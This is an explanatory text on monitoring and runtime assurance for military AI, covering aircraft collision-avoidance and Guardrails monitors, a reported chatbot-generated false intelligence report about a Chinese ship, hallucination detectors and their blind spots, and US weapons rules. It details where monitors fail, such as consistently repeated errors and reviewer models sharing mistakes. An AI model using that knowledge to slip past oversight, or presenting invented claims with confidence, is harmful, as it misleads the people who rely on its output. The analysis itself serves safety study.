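That was the fourth save on record. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighters, had counted three confirmed saves before it, when the software was on more than 600 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, later put the total at 10 pilots and nine F-16s in a post that Defence Blog reproduced. This company figure is old, and the true number is probably higher by now. The F-35 has also had the system since 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving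 collision avoidance technology*.

Air Combat Command also reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560, with 95% confidence. Testing alone could never establish the rate required in civil aviation for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours, which is a good reason to keep the backup simple enough to analyse on paper.

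### AI agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for flight research. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI agents began flying it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The agents had learned to dogfight in what the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, called "billions" of simulations, where they consistently beat human pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that these simulations had no rule against breaking the aircraft. The team added structural limits before the real flights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the early agents also hadn't been trained on combat training rules or weapons engagement zones. Their victories in simulation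 are therefore weak evidence of how well they would fight within a real aircraft's limits.

The programme used safety algorithms for the AI pilot and separate fail-safes, according to Breaking Defense, which also reports that the team sometimes changed the flight-control software within a day. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in total. Two safety pilots were on board during the preparatory flights, and according to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots could disengage the AI independently of it. They never took control in the 21 preparatory missions or the dogfights. DARPA (2023) reported some differences between the early flights and the simulations, but no major problems.

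A safety pilot would have been of limited help when the aircraft were closest. An officer at the test pilot school said that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was probably their closing speed, though Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the X-62A flew at Mach 2. At that closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, hardly enough time to recognise a mistake and correct it.

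DARPA's main published safety result is that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. The results of the dogfights are classified. The agents may have learned to fly safely, or the fail-safes may have kept correcting them. Determining which would require knowing how often the fail-safes changed an agent's commands. The published accounts also don't separate the limits that the agents learned in training from those that an independent monitor enforced. The difference matters because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, rewarding safe behaviour in training doesn't guarantee it in operation.

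In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while AI agents manoeuvred against a simulated threat. According to FlightGlobal, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

### Mixing the pilot's commands with the backup's

A later experiment on the same aircraft is much better documented. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights in September 2024 with a monitor called Guardrails. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

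Guardrails mixes the two sets of commands instead of switching between them:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

$\beta$ determines how close the aircraft gets to the limit before the backup becomes noticeable. With $\beta = 2$, the backup's share is 2% at $h = 2$, 37% at $h = 0.5$ and 100% at $h = 0$. The pilot feels growing resistance near the limit and gets full control back after turning away.

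The team enforced a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a load between 0.2 and 4 g, and a geofence. When there are several limits, $h$ is the smallest of the separate margins. The backup was a level 180° turn, which takes the aircraft away from the fence without bringing it closer to the floor or ceiling. For the load limit, the software capped the pilot's command.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, including one in which the pilot repeatedly flew at the fence for ten minutes. The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, though, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. The jet also bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the monitor intervened rather early near the floor.

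A hostile pilot is a reasonable substitute for a faulty AI agent, since the mathematics is the same for both. However, a network could change its commands faster or more erratically than a person moving a stick, and the tests didn't cover that.

### Limits that a weapon can compute

Some limits on the use of force work in the same way as an altitude floor. Before release, software can predict where and when a weapon will hit, and it can check three margins:

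- the distance from the predicted impact point to the edge of the approved area
- the time between the predicted impact and the end of the approved period
- the distance from the impact point to each place on a no-strike list, minus a protective radius

The monitor allows the release only if every margin is positive. Suppose a bomb would land 900 metres inside the approved area, 40 seconds before the period ends and 420 metres from a listed hospital with a protective radius of 300 metres. The margins are then 900 metres, 40 seconds and 120 metres, so the monitor allows the release. If the bomb's aiming error can reach 150 metres, the software has to subtract that from the distances. The hospital's margin becomes −30 metres, and the monitor blocks the release. The AI component that chose the target has no influence on this result.

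Whether a building is a school doesn't follow from the aircraft's position, speed or fuel, and no equation of motion can be used to predict it. The National Academies note that engineers don't know how to write a formal specification even for the statement that there is a car in an image. A designer could define $h$ as +1 when a classifier labels an object a missile launcher and −1 when it labels it a school, and the switch would then enforce this rule perfectly. But the guarantee would cover only the classifier's label, so $h$ would still be +1 if the classifier mistook a school for a launcher.

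A wrong identification also doesn't develop gradually. An aircraft loses height over several seconds, so the monitor can wait until the last safe moment to act, but a drone that has mistaken a school for a target is equally wrong throughout its approach.

A no-strike list avoids the need for a classifier, but the list has to be correct. If the school is missing from it, all three margins can still be positive. Auto GCAS has a similar weakness, since it would presumably miss a new tower that isn't on its terrain map. But a no-strike list can go out of date faster than a map of mountains, because people can turn an office into a school within weeks.

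### The cost of a fallback

Every fallback limits the mission in some way. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence at 200 metres per second needs a distance of $V^2/(g \tan\phi)$ to turn parallel to the fence in a level turn with bank angle $\phi$. At a bank of 60°, that is about 2.4 kilometres, plus the distance covered while rolling, so a pilot can't fly straight at the fence in the last 2.4 kilometres of permitted airspace. A bank of 75° reduces this to 1.1 kilometres but requires 3.9 g, nearly all of the 4 g allowed in the Guardrails tests. Singletary and colleagues also mention rapid losses of speed in some tests, and a slow fighter is vulnerable in combat.

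Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with a separate monitor and recovery for each danger, in which the aircraft responds to the most urgent danger first. It might avoid the ground by flying through a geofence, and whether that is acceptable depends on what is behind the fence. A single recovery that respects both limits is better, but it takes more time and money to develop. Any runtime assurance system also adds parts that can fail and new openings for cyberattack, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simpler primary controller would do.

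The obvious fallback for a weapon is not to fire. Like abstention, holding fire is far more dangerous when the target is an incoming missile than when it is a parked truck, so a monitor for air defence may need a second weapon as its backup.

After a bomb is released, the fallback gets harder to carry out with every second. United States rules require an autonomous weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits to terminate the engagement or ask an operator, but a bomb in flight can't stop or circle while it waits. A bomb that can accelerate sideways at 1 g can shift its impact point by about 490 metres in the last ten seconds and by about 120 metres in the last five. If it is heading for the centre of a protected circle of 300 metres radius, the command to divert must arrive at least 7.8 seconds before impact, and an empty place to fall must be within reach.

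## A false intelligence report written with a chatbot

In spring 2026, the US military called off an operation shortly before armed troops were due to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It had planned the boarding because an intelligence report wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on the ship. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. People found the error before the boarding began, so the military only had to cancel the operation.

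### One news story and its retellings

The story comes from a CNN article published on 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on anonymous sources. Most other outlets retold the CNN article, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

The analyst worked for a special operations command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says this intelligence originated with US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

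Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN passage that gives the number of sources for each claim. Four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed troops were preparing to board, and two sources said military aircraft were in the air. The best-known line, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", comes from one person.

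How the error was found is much less clear. CNN reports that officials "dug deeper" just before the operation and found that the report was partly AI-generated and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) adds that they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies, which is plausible but not in the CNN passage. Nobody has explained what prompted the officials to look. No account mentions a software alarm, so this was apparently a silent failure until people checked.

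CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The ship's name and the exact date are not public, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The Czech news channel ČT24 writes that the ship sailed under the Chinese flag, was bound for Iran and was minutes from being intercepted, but gives no source for these details.

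The tool is also unknown. It could have been a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but gives no evidence that the analyst used it. Others have suspected the Maven system, but ČT24 notes that there is no evidence for that either.

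The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's requests for comment. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Warner, Reed and Coons want inspectors general to investigate the case and look for others that the public hasn't heard about. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats also cited the case in a letter to the president and asked for a briefing by 11 November.

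The chatbot may have invented the cargo, which is what people usually mean by a hallucination, or misread a real entry, for example by taking an ordinary industrial part for a weapon component. The intercepted signals could also have been misleading, although CNN's sources blame the chatbot. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and a check that catches invented cargo may miss a misread entry.

### Free text instead of a label

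A chatbot has no fixed list of labels to choose from. It runs on a large language model, which writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible continuation and then picks one, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole answer is the product

$$P(\text{answer}) = p(t_1)\,p(t_2 \mid t_1)\cdots p(t_n \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{n-1})$$

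This number combines uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. "The ship carries pump parts" and "There are pump components on board" have the same meaning, but the model assigns each sentence its own probability. If it assigns 90% to the meaning and there are 30 equally likely ways to phrase it, each sentence gets only 3%. A monitor that treated 3% as a sign of doubt would raise an alarm about a good answer.

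Good writing is no evidence of a correct answer either. Models learn grammar, tone and layout from their training text, and they can apply these to a false claim as easily as to a true one. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) makes this point about the ship. Fog in a picture is visible, and an out-of-distribution monitor can measure it, but a false sentence about a ship's cargo can use the same words that a true one would.

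A report also makes many claims. If 19 are right and one is wrong, a single score for the whole text is of little use, particularly if the wrong claim is the reason for boarding a ship. Most of the methods below therefore start by splitting the text into separate claims.

### Asking the same question again

A model that invents an answer will often invent a different one when asked again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. A monitor can detect this kind of disagreement and treat it as a warning without access to the right answer.

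Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested the idea in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies, and people marked each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate or not. The monitor generated 20 more versions of each biography and checked whether they supported each sentence in the original. Its average precision was about 93%. This is the share of flagged sentences that were inaccurate, averaged over different thresholds. Flagging sentences at random would have achieved 73%, because that share of the sentences contained an inaccuracy.

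Semantic entropy turns disagreement into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. The monitor asks the same question several times, perhaps ten. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$, which the monitor can estimate from the share of answers in it, then

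$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings.

Suppose a ship really carries pump parts and a monitor prompts a chatbot ten times to identify the cargo. No two answers use the same words, so entropy calculated from the wording would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30, in every row of this table.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Wrong answers | Semantic entropy |
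|---|---|---|
| 10 pump parts | 0 | 0 |
| 9 pump parts, 1 centrifuge parts | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 pump parts, 3 centrifuge parts, 2 pipe fittings | 5 | 1.03 |
| 10 centrifuge parts | 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would accept the first two rows and raise an alarm on the third. It would also accept the last row, in which every answer is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, which included general knowledge, biomedical questions and mathematical word problems. The average AUROC was 79%, where 50% is chance. Entropy without the grouping by meaning reached 69%, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 70%. The grouping helps, but 79% is modest for a monitor. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the right answers misses about 56%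 of the wrong ones. In 1,000 answers with 50 wrong, it would catch 22 of the wrong answers and raise 95 false alarms.

For longer texts, the team's software splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and puts those questions back to the model. An intelligence report could go through the same process. The extra answers take time and money, but ten or twenty more queries cost little compared with sending aircraft towards a ship. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, save most of that time and money by estimating the entropy from the model's internal values while it writes a single answer. This requires access to those values, which users of a commercial chatbot generally don't have.

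### Errors that come back every time

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of every method that looks for disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random choice of tokens. They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because of bad training data or faulty reasoning.

These consistent errors may now be a larger part of the problem. Most of the models in the 2024 experiment were small ones from 2023, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is probably right that recent models are less likely to make things up. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that bigger models mainly reduce the errors that vary from one answer to the next. Errors that a model repeats in every sample stayed about as frequent or became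 more frequent as models grew, and all four types of detection method tested had serious trouble with them. A monitor that did well on older models could therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that better models make, because the kind it was good at catching is becoming rarer.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty even though they answered a slightly reworded version of the question correctly. This suggests that a monitor should reword the question as well as repeat it.

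For the ship, the result of repeated sampling depends on how likely the chatbot was to repeat its answer. If each query had a 50% chance of producing the nuclear answer, ten further queries would all have produced it about 0.1% of the time. If the chance was 95%, all ten would have agreed about 60% of the time. So repeated sampling would probably have exposed the answer if the chatbot had invented it, but probably not if the chatbot had misread an ambiguous entry, because it would have read the same entry each time.

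The analyst's question also matters, but nobody has published it. "Could this cargo be part of a nuclear programme?" suggests an answer in a way that "What is this cargo?" does not. If the question was leading, it would still have been leading when repeated ten times.

### Asking how sure the model is

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot how confident it is, as a percentage. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried this with several models in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and found that the figures were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggest the models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence. In one comparison, the stated figures separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 52%, hardly better than chance. Methods that used the model's internal probabilities reached 61%.

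OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but that later training it to be a helpful assistant made the calibration considerably worse.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who select for high scores favor models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a guess with a 90% chance of being right gains $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$ points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above 90%.

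Models have become better at abstaining in this way. In an article accompanying the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers while losing only two points of accuracy, but when it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right. These were small models from 2025 answering from memory without a search tool, so the percentages don't apply to a current system with access to documents.

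No account mentions a confidence figure for the claim about the ship's cargo. If the analyst had asked for one, the chatbot would probably have given a high number, which would have made the report more convincing. US intelligence assessments often state low, moderate or high confidence, and readers take this as an analyst's judgement. Analysts shouldn't use a chatbot's number for that rating unless the chatbot's calibration has been tested on similar questions.

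### Checking each claim against a source

Agreement and confidence both come from the model itself. Source checking brings in outside evidence, and it usually works like this:

1. Software splits the text into single claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with the ship's name.
3. It searches a collection of documents for relevant passages.
4. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

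*Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a checker, built with Google Search. The team compared its verdicts with those of paid human annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The team examined 100 of the disagreements and found the software right in 76. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, the software was wrong on about 7% of the claims, plus any on which it and the annotators made the same mistake. It cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

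Those claims were about well-documented subjects, so a web search finds many pages on them. A single ship's cargo might appear only in one manifest and a few intercepted messages. The checker then has less to search, but if an entry is wrong, there is nothing to compare it with.

A model with access to documents can still use them incorrectly. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial legal research tools, which look up cases before they answer, on about 200 questions. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim, an error that a reader would miss by checking only that the case exists. The tools date from 2024 and have presumably improved, but the analyst's chatbot also had access to documents and still got the cargo wrong.

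Of all these techniques, source checking was the most likely to flag the claim about the ship. A manifest is very unlikely to describe anything as a component of a nuclear weapons programme, so the claim had to be an inference. A checker that compared it with the manifest should have returned "not stated" and sent the analyst back to the entry. This would have caught an invented claim, and probably a misreading too, because the analyst would have seen the original wording beside the claim.

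Intelligence analysts are supposed to draw inferences, so much of what they correctly conclude is not in any single document, and a strict checker would flag all of it. The checker is more useful if it tests each step of the inference separately. For the ship, the steps might be that the manifest lists a certain item, that the item has a use in weapons work, and that this shipment is going to a weapons programme. An analyst can find a source for each step or admit that there is none. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements.

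If the intercepted signals were misleading, every step could have had a source, and the checker would have approved the report.

### Using another model as a reviewer

A second model can check the report for mistakes. Having the same model check its own report may not help at all. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review and correct its own solutions to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Newer models, which developers train to check their reasoning, may well do better, but the result is a good reason not to treat asking a model "are you sure?" as a safety check.

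A different company's model is more independent, but less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

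A reviewer that makes the same error as the first model will approve it. Suppose the reviewer also answers the analyst's question, raises an alarm if its answer differs, and is wrong on 20% of all questions. If its errors were independent of the first model's and random among three wrong options, it would repeat about 7 of every 100 errors. Now suppose that hard questions are hard for both, so the reviewer is wrong on half of the questions the first model got wrong, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. The reviewer then repeats 30 of every 100 errors. The 50% is an assumption, but as with the two monitors in fog, multiplying the separate error rates would give far too optimistic a result.

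Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that models used as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable.

The second model is still useful for catching errors that the first one repeats every time. Tan and colleagues detected more of these by adding the internal values of a different model to their detector. It also helps to give the second model the original manifest and an open question, but not the first model's conclusion, which could influence its answer.

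A second model might have read the ship's manifest entry correctly. But an analyst who switched from one government tool to another could not have been sure of using a different model. If the internal tools really are mostly copies of commercial products, two of them may run on the same model under different names. Hindustan Times reports, citing experts interviewed by CNN, that different parts of the government use different tools and that there is no single set of standards for verifying their output.

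### The second use of AI

The analyst used AI twice, and the second use did as much as the first to get the claim accepted. ČT24 reports that a different AI put the claim into military format, but Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* says only that the analyst used AI a second time, so it may have been the same chatbot.

This step involved no review. A formatting tool is supposed to change the layout but not the content, so even one that worked perfectly would have passed on the false claim. Comparing the finished report with the chatbot's answer would have shown no discrepancy, so a source check at this stage has to go back to the manifest.

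Formatting a chatbot's answer as a standard report can also remove the remaining signs of doubt. The answer may contain words such as "possibly" or "consistent with", and its reader knows that it came from a chatbot. In the report, the same claim appears under the usual headings, and Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* says that military officials trust this kind of document. It is unknown whether the chatbot hedged its answer about the ship. The officials apparently learned that AI had been involved only when they examined the report closely.

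The simplest safeguard here would be for the reporting software to attach a record to each claim showing which tool produced it, from which documents, and whether a person has compared it with them. Although this would not detect errors, it would have marked the claim about the ship as "chatbot, manifest and intercepts, not compared". An officer could have seen this when the report arrived and asked for the manifest before any aircraft took off.

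## The United States rules on failure detection in weapons

The chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship was not part of a weapon, so the main American rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, almost certainly did not apply to it. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers systems ranging from guided munitions that can select targets automatically to armed vehicles, but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

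The directive divides weapons by what the operator still decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, identify and rank potential targets.

### The clauses on detecting failures

The directive includes five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The "governable" principle comes closest to a requirement for self-monitoring. AI capabilities must have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principle doesn't specify whether software or a person must detect the problem. A monitor on the classifier would meet the requirement, and an operator who notices a fault on the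 screen presumably would too.

The duty to stop is more concrete. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon flying on its own can comply only if it checks its position and the time against the limits, so the clause in effect requires a simple form of runtime assurance. If the limits include visibility or viewing angle, the weapon also needs an operational design domain (ODD) monitor. The clause offers no protection if the weapon misidentifies a fuel truck as a missile launcher within the permitted area and time.

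Operators must also get "transparent feedback on system status". A warning to the Patriot crew in 2003 that their Mode 1 codes were missing would have been such feedback. The text doesn't mention confidence figures or unfamiliar inputs, so a system could arguably comply by showing a green light whenever its classifier is running, even if the classifier gets every image wrong.

After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must be verified and tested to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers have to identify new operating states and changes in how the system moves from one state to another. These terms suit software with modes such as search, track and engage. Retraining a classifier may change thousands of its answers without adding a mode, so a tester who looked only for new states might find nothing to retest. The general duty to test changes would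 still apply, but only to the extent that officials consider "appropriate".

Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the environment, the data inputs and the use of the weapon that could contribute to failures. This requirement addresses the problem of 2003, when nobody had adjusted Patriot's criteria to the conditions in Iraq. The clause does not require a monitor that checks each output before the weapon fires, so a team that reviewed the weapon's logs every three months could satisfy it.

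### "Acceptable levels" of failure

The directive defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. This is broader than Avižienis and colleagues' definition, because a system can fail in this sense when people merely believe that it has. It also covers errors in both directions, so a monitor's false alarm that stops a ship's defences from firing during a missile attack is also a failure.

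The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A monitor that blocked every shot would miss no errors, but it would not meet this standard.

The trade-off has a simple form. Suppose a label has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong engagement does harm $C_w$, and failing to engage a real target does harm $C_m$. Holding fire does less harm on average when

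$$p > \frac{C_m}{C_m + C_w}$$

If hitting the wrong truck is nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape, the weapon should hold fire whenever $p$, the probability that the target is wrong, is above 10%. If letting a missile reach the ship is four times as bad as shooting at the wrong object, the threshold is 80%. The directive doesn't put a value on either harm, so whoever sets the threshold decides what "acceptable" means. The rule also needs a calibrated $p$, which the Air Force's 2021 target recogniser could not have supplied.

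The definition of an unintended engagement is also open to interpretation. It covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to be targets. If software misidentifies a fuel truck as a launcher and an officer approves the strike, the officer intends to hit that vehicle but does not intend to hit a fuel truck. The sensible reading is that this counts as an unintended engagement, but a programme that recorded only weapons that missed the approved object would have no failure to report.

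### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not set a detection rate or a limit on false alarms, and it does not name any monitoring technique. The three runway monitors together missed about half of the model's errors, and an official could judge that performance sufficient or insufficient without contradicting the directive.

US policy makes the under secretary of defense for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and of "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For AI, the corresponding clause covers only requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy, so someone still has to turn "detect and avoid unintended consequences" into something a tester can measure.

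The directive sets no numerical requirements for failure detection, and it doesn't require a separate number for each weapon. There are good reasons to leave numbers out of a directive that covers so many weapons, but they are arguments for setting a number for each one. The tolerable false-alarm rate differs from one weapon to another, and numbers take a lot of testing to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors, testers would have to see it catch 299 errors in a row. If the component is wrong on 5% of its outputs, collecting that many errors takes about 6,000 outputs with known correct answers.

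### Exemptions, the waiver and decision-support software

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets
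- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

A new system like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably be exempt from review by senior officials. It would qualify as a semi-autonomous weapon if its crew selected each target, or as a base defense if it fired automatically under supervision. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. An analyst told Breaking Defense at the time that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Exempt weapons still have to pass the tests that the directive requires of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

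The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the waiver clause sets no expiry date. A waiver doesn't cover the testing rules, but it removes the senior reviewers' check of the monitoring regime. There is still a more general duty to monitor for changes that call for new tests. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for continuing to allow waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

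It is unclear whether the directive covers decision-support software. The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software identifies targets, points them out to operators and ranks them, which is similar to what the Maven system does. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", which the dictionary has long defined as one or more weapons with all the related equipment they need to be self-sufficient. Lawyers could argue about whether a headquarters server is related equipment, so the directive might apply to a target-ranking model on a launcher's computer but not to the same model on that server.

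*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, argues that the lethal decision happens in the software that selects targets and directs weapons, and that the directive should cover that software. Its proposed definition still depends on selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention, so a tool that requires an officer's approval might not count as autonomous. If the directive treated such a tool as semi-autonomous, its developers would have to test and monitor it, but it would be exempt from senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update of the definitions.

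### Software criticality under MIL-STD-882E

The directive refers to a much more specific military standard for engineering safe software, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The standard describes how to eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise reduce the risk. According to AcqNotes, a guide to Pentagon purchasing, safety engineers must also assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons in this process.

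For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Engineers can rarely estimate a credible failure probability for new software, so the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. Severity has four levels. "Catastrophic" includes any death, "critical" includes permanent partial disability, "marginal" includes injuries that cause lost working days, and "negligible" covers lesser harm. Financial losses and environmental damage also count toward severity. Severity and control together determine a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

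| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for a planned intervention to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent harm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
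| 3 Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor provides safety-related information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

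The index determines how thoroughly the developers must check the software. At index 1, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, they don't have to analyse the code, and at index 3, they don't have to analyse the design either. At index 4, they only have to run safety tests, and at index 5, the standard requires no safety work.

In the fuel-truck example, mistakes by the component that ranks targets can kill people, so the severity is catastrophic and only the control category is in doubt. If a strike requires an officer's approval, it won't happen if the officer does nothing, so an engineer can call the component influential, which gives an index of 3.

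If the same component instead sends its top target to an armed drone, and the strike goes ahead unless the officer cancels it within 30 seconds, the officer has to act immediately to prevent harm. The component is then in category 2 and its index is 1. The developers must now analyse the design and the code as well, although the model, its training data and its error rate have not changed.

The classification also affects who can accept the risk when developers skip some of the analysis. Under the standard, that risk is rated medium at index 3 and high at index 1. The Pentagon's purchasing rules let a programme manager accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one.

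A strict engineer might dispute even the lower classification, because approval may become a formality if an officer has to approve a target every few seconds. Category 3 covers information for critical decisions, but it requires several independent safeguards for each hazard, and a hurried officer counts as one at most. The system would then belong in category 2, even though it waits for approval.

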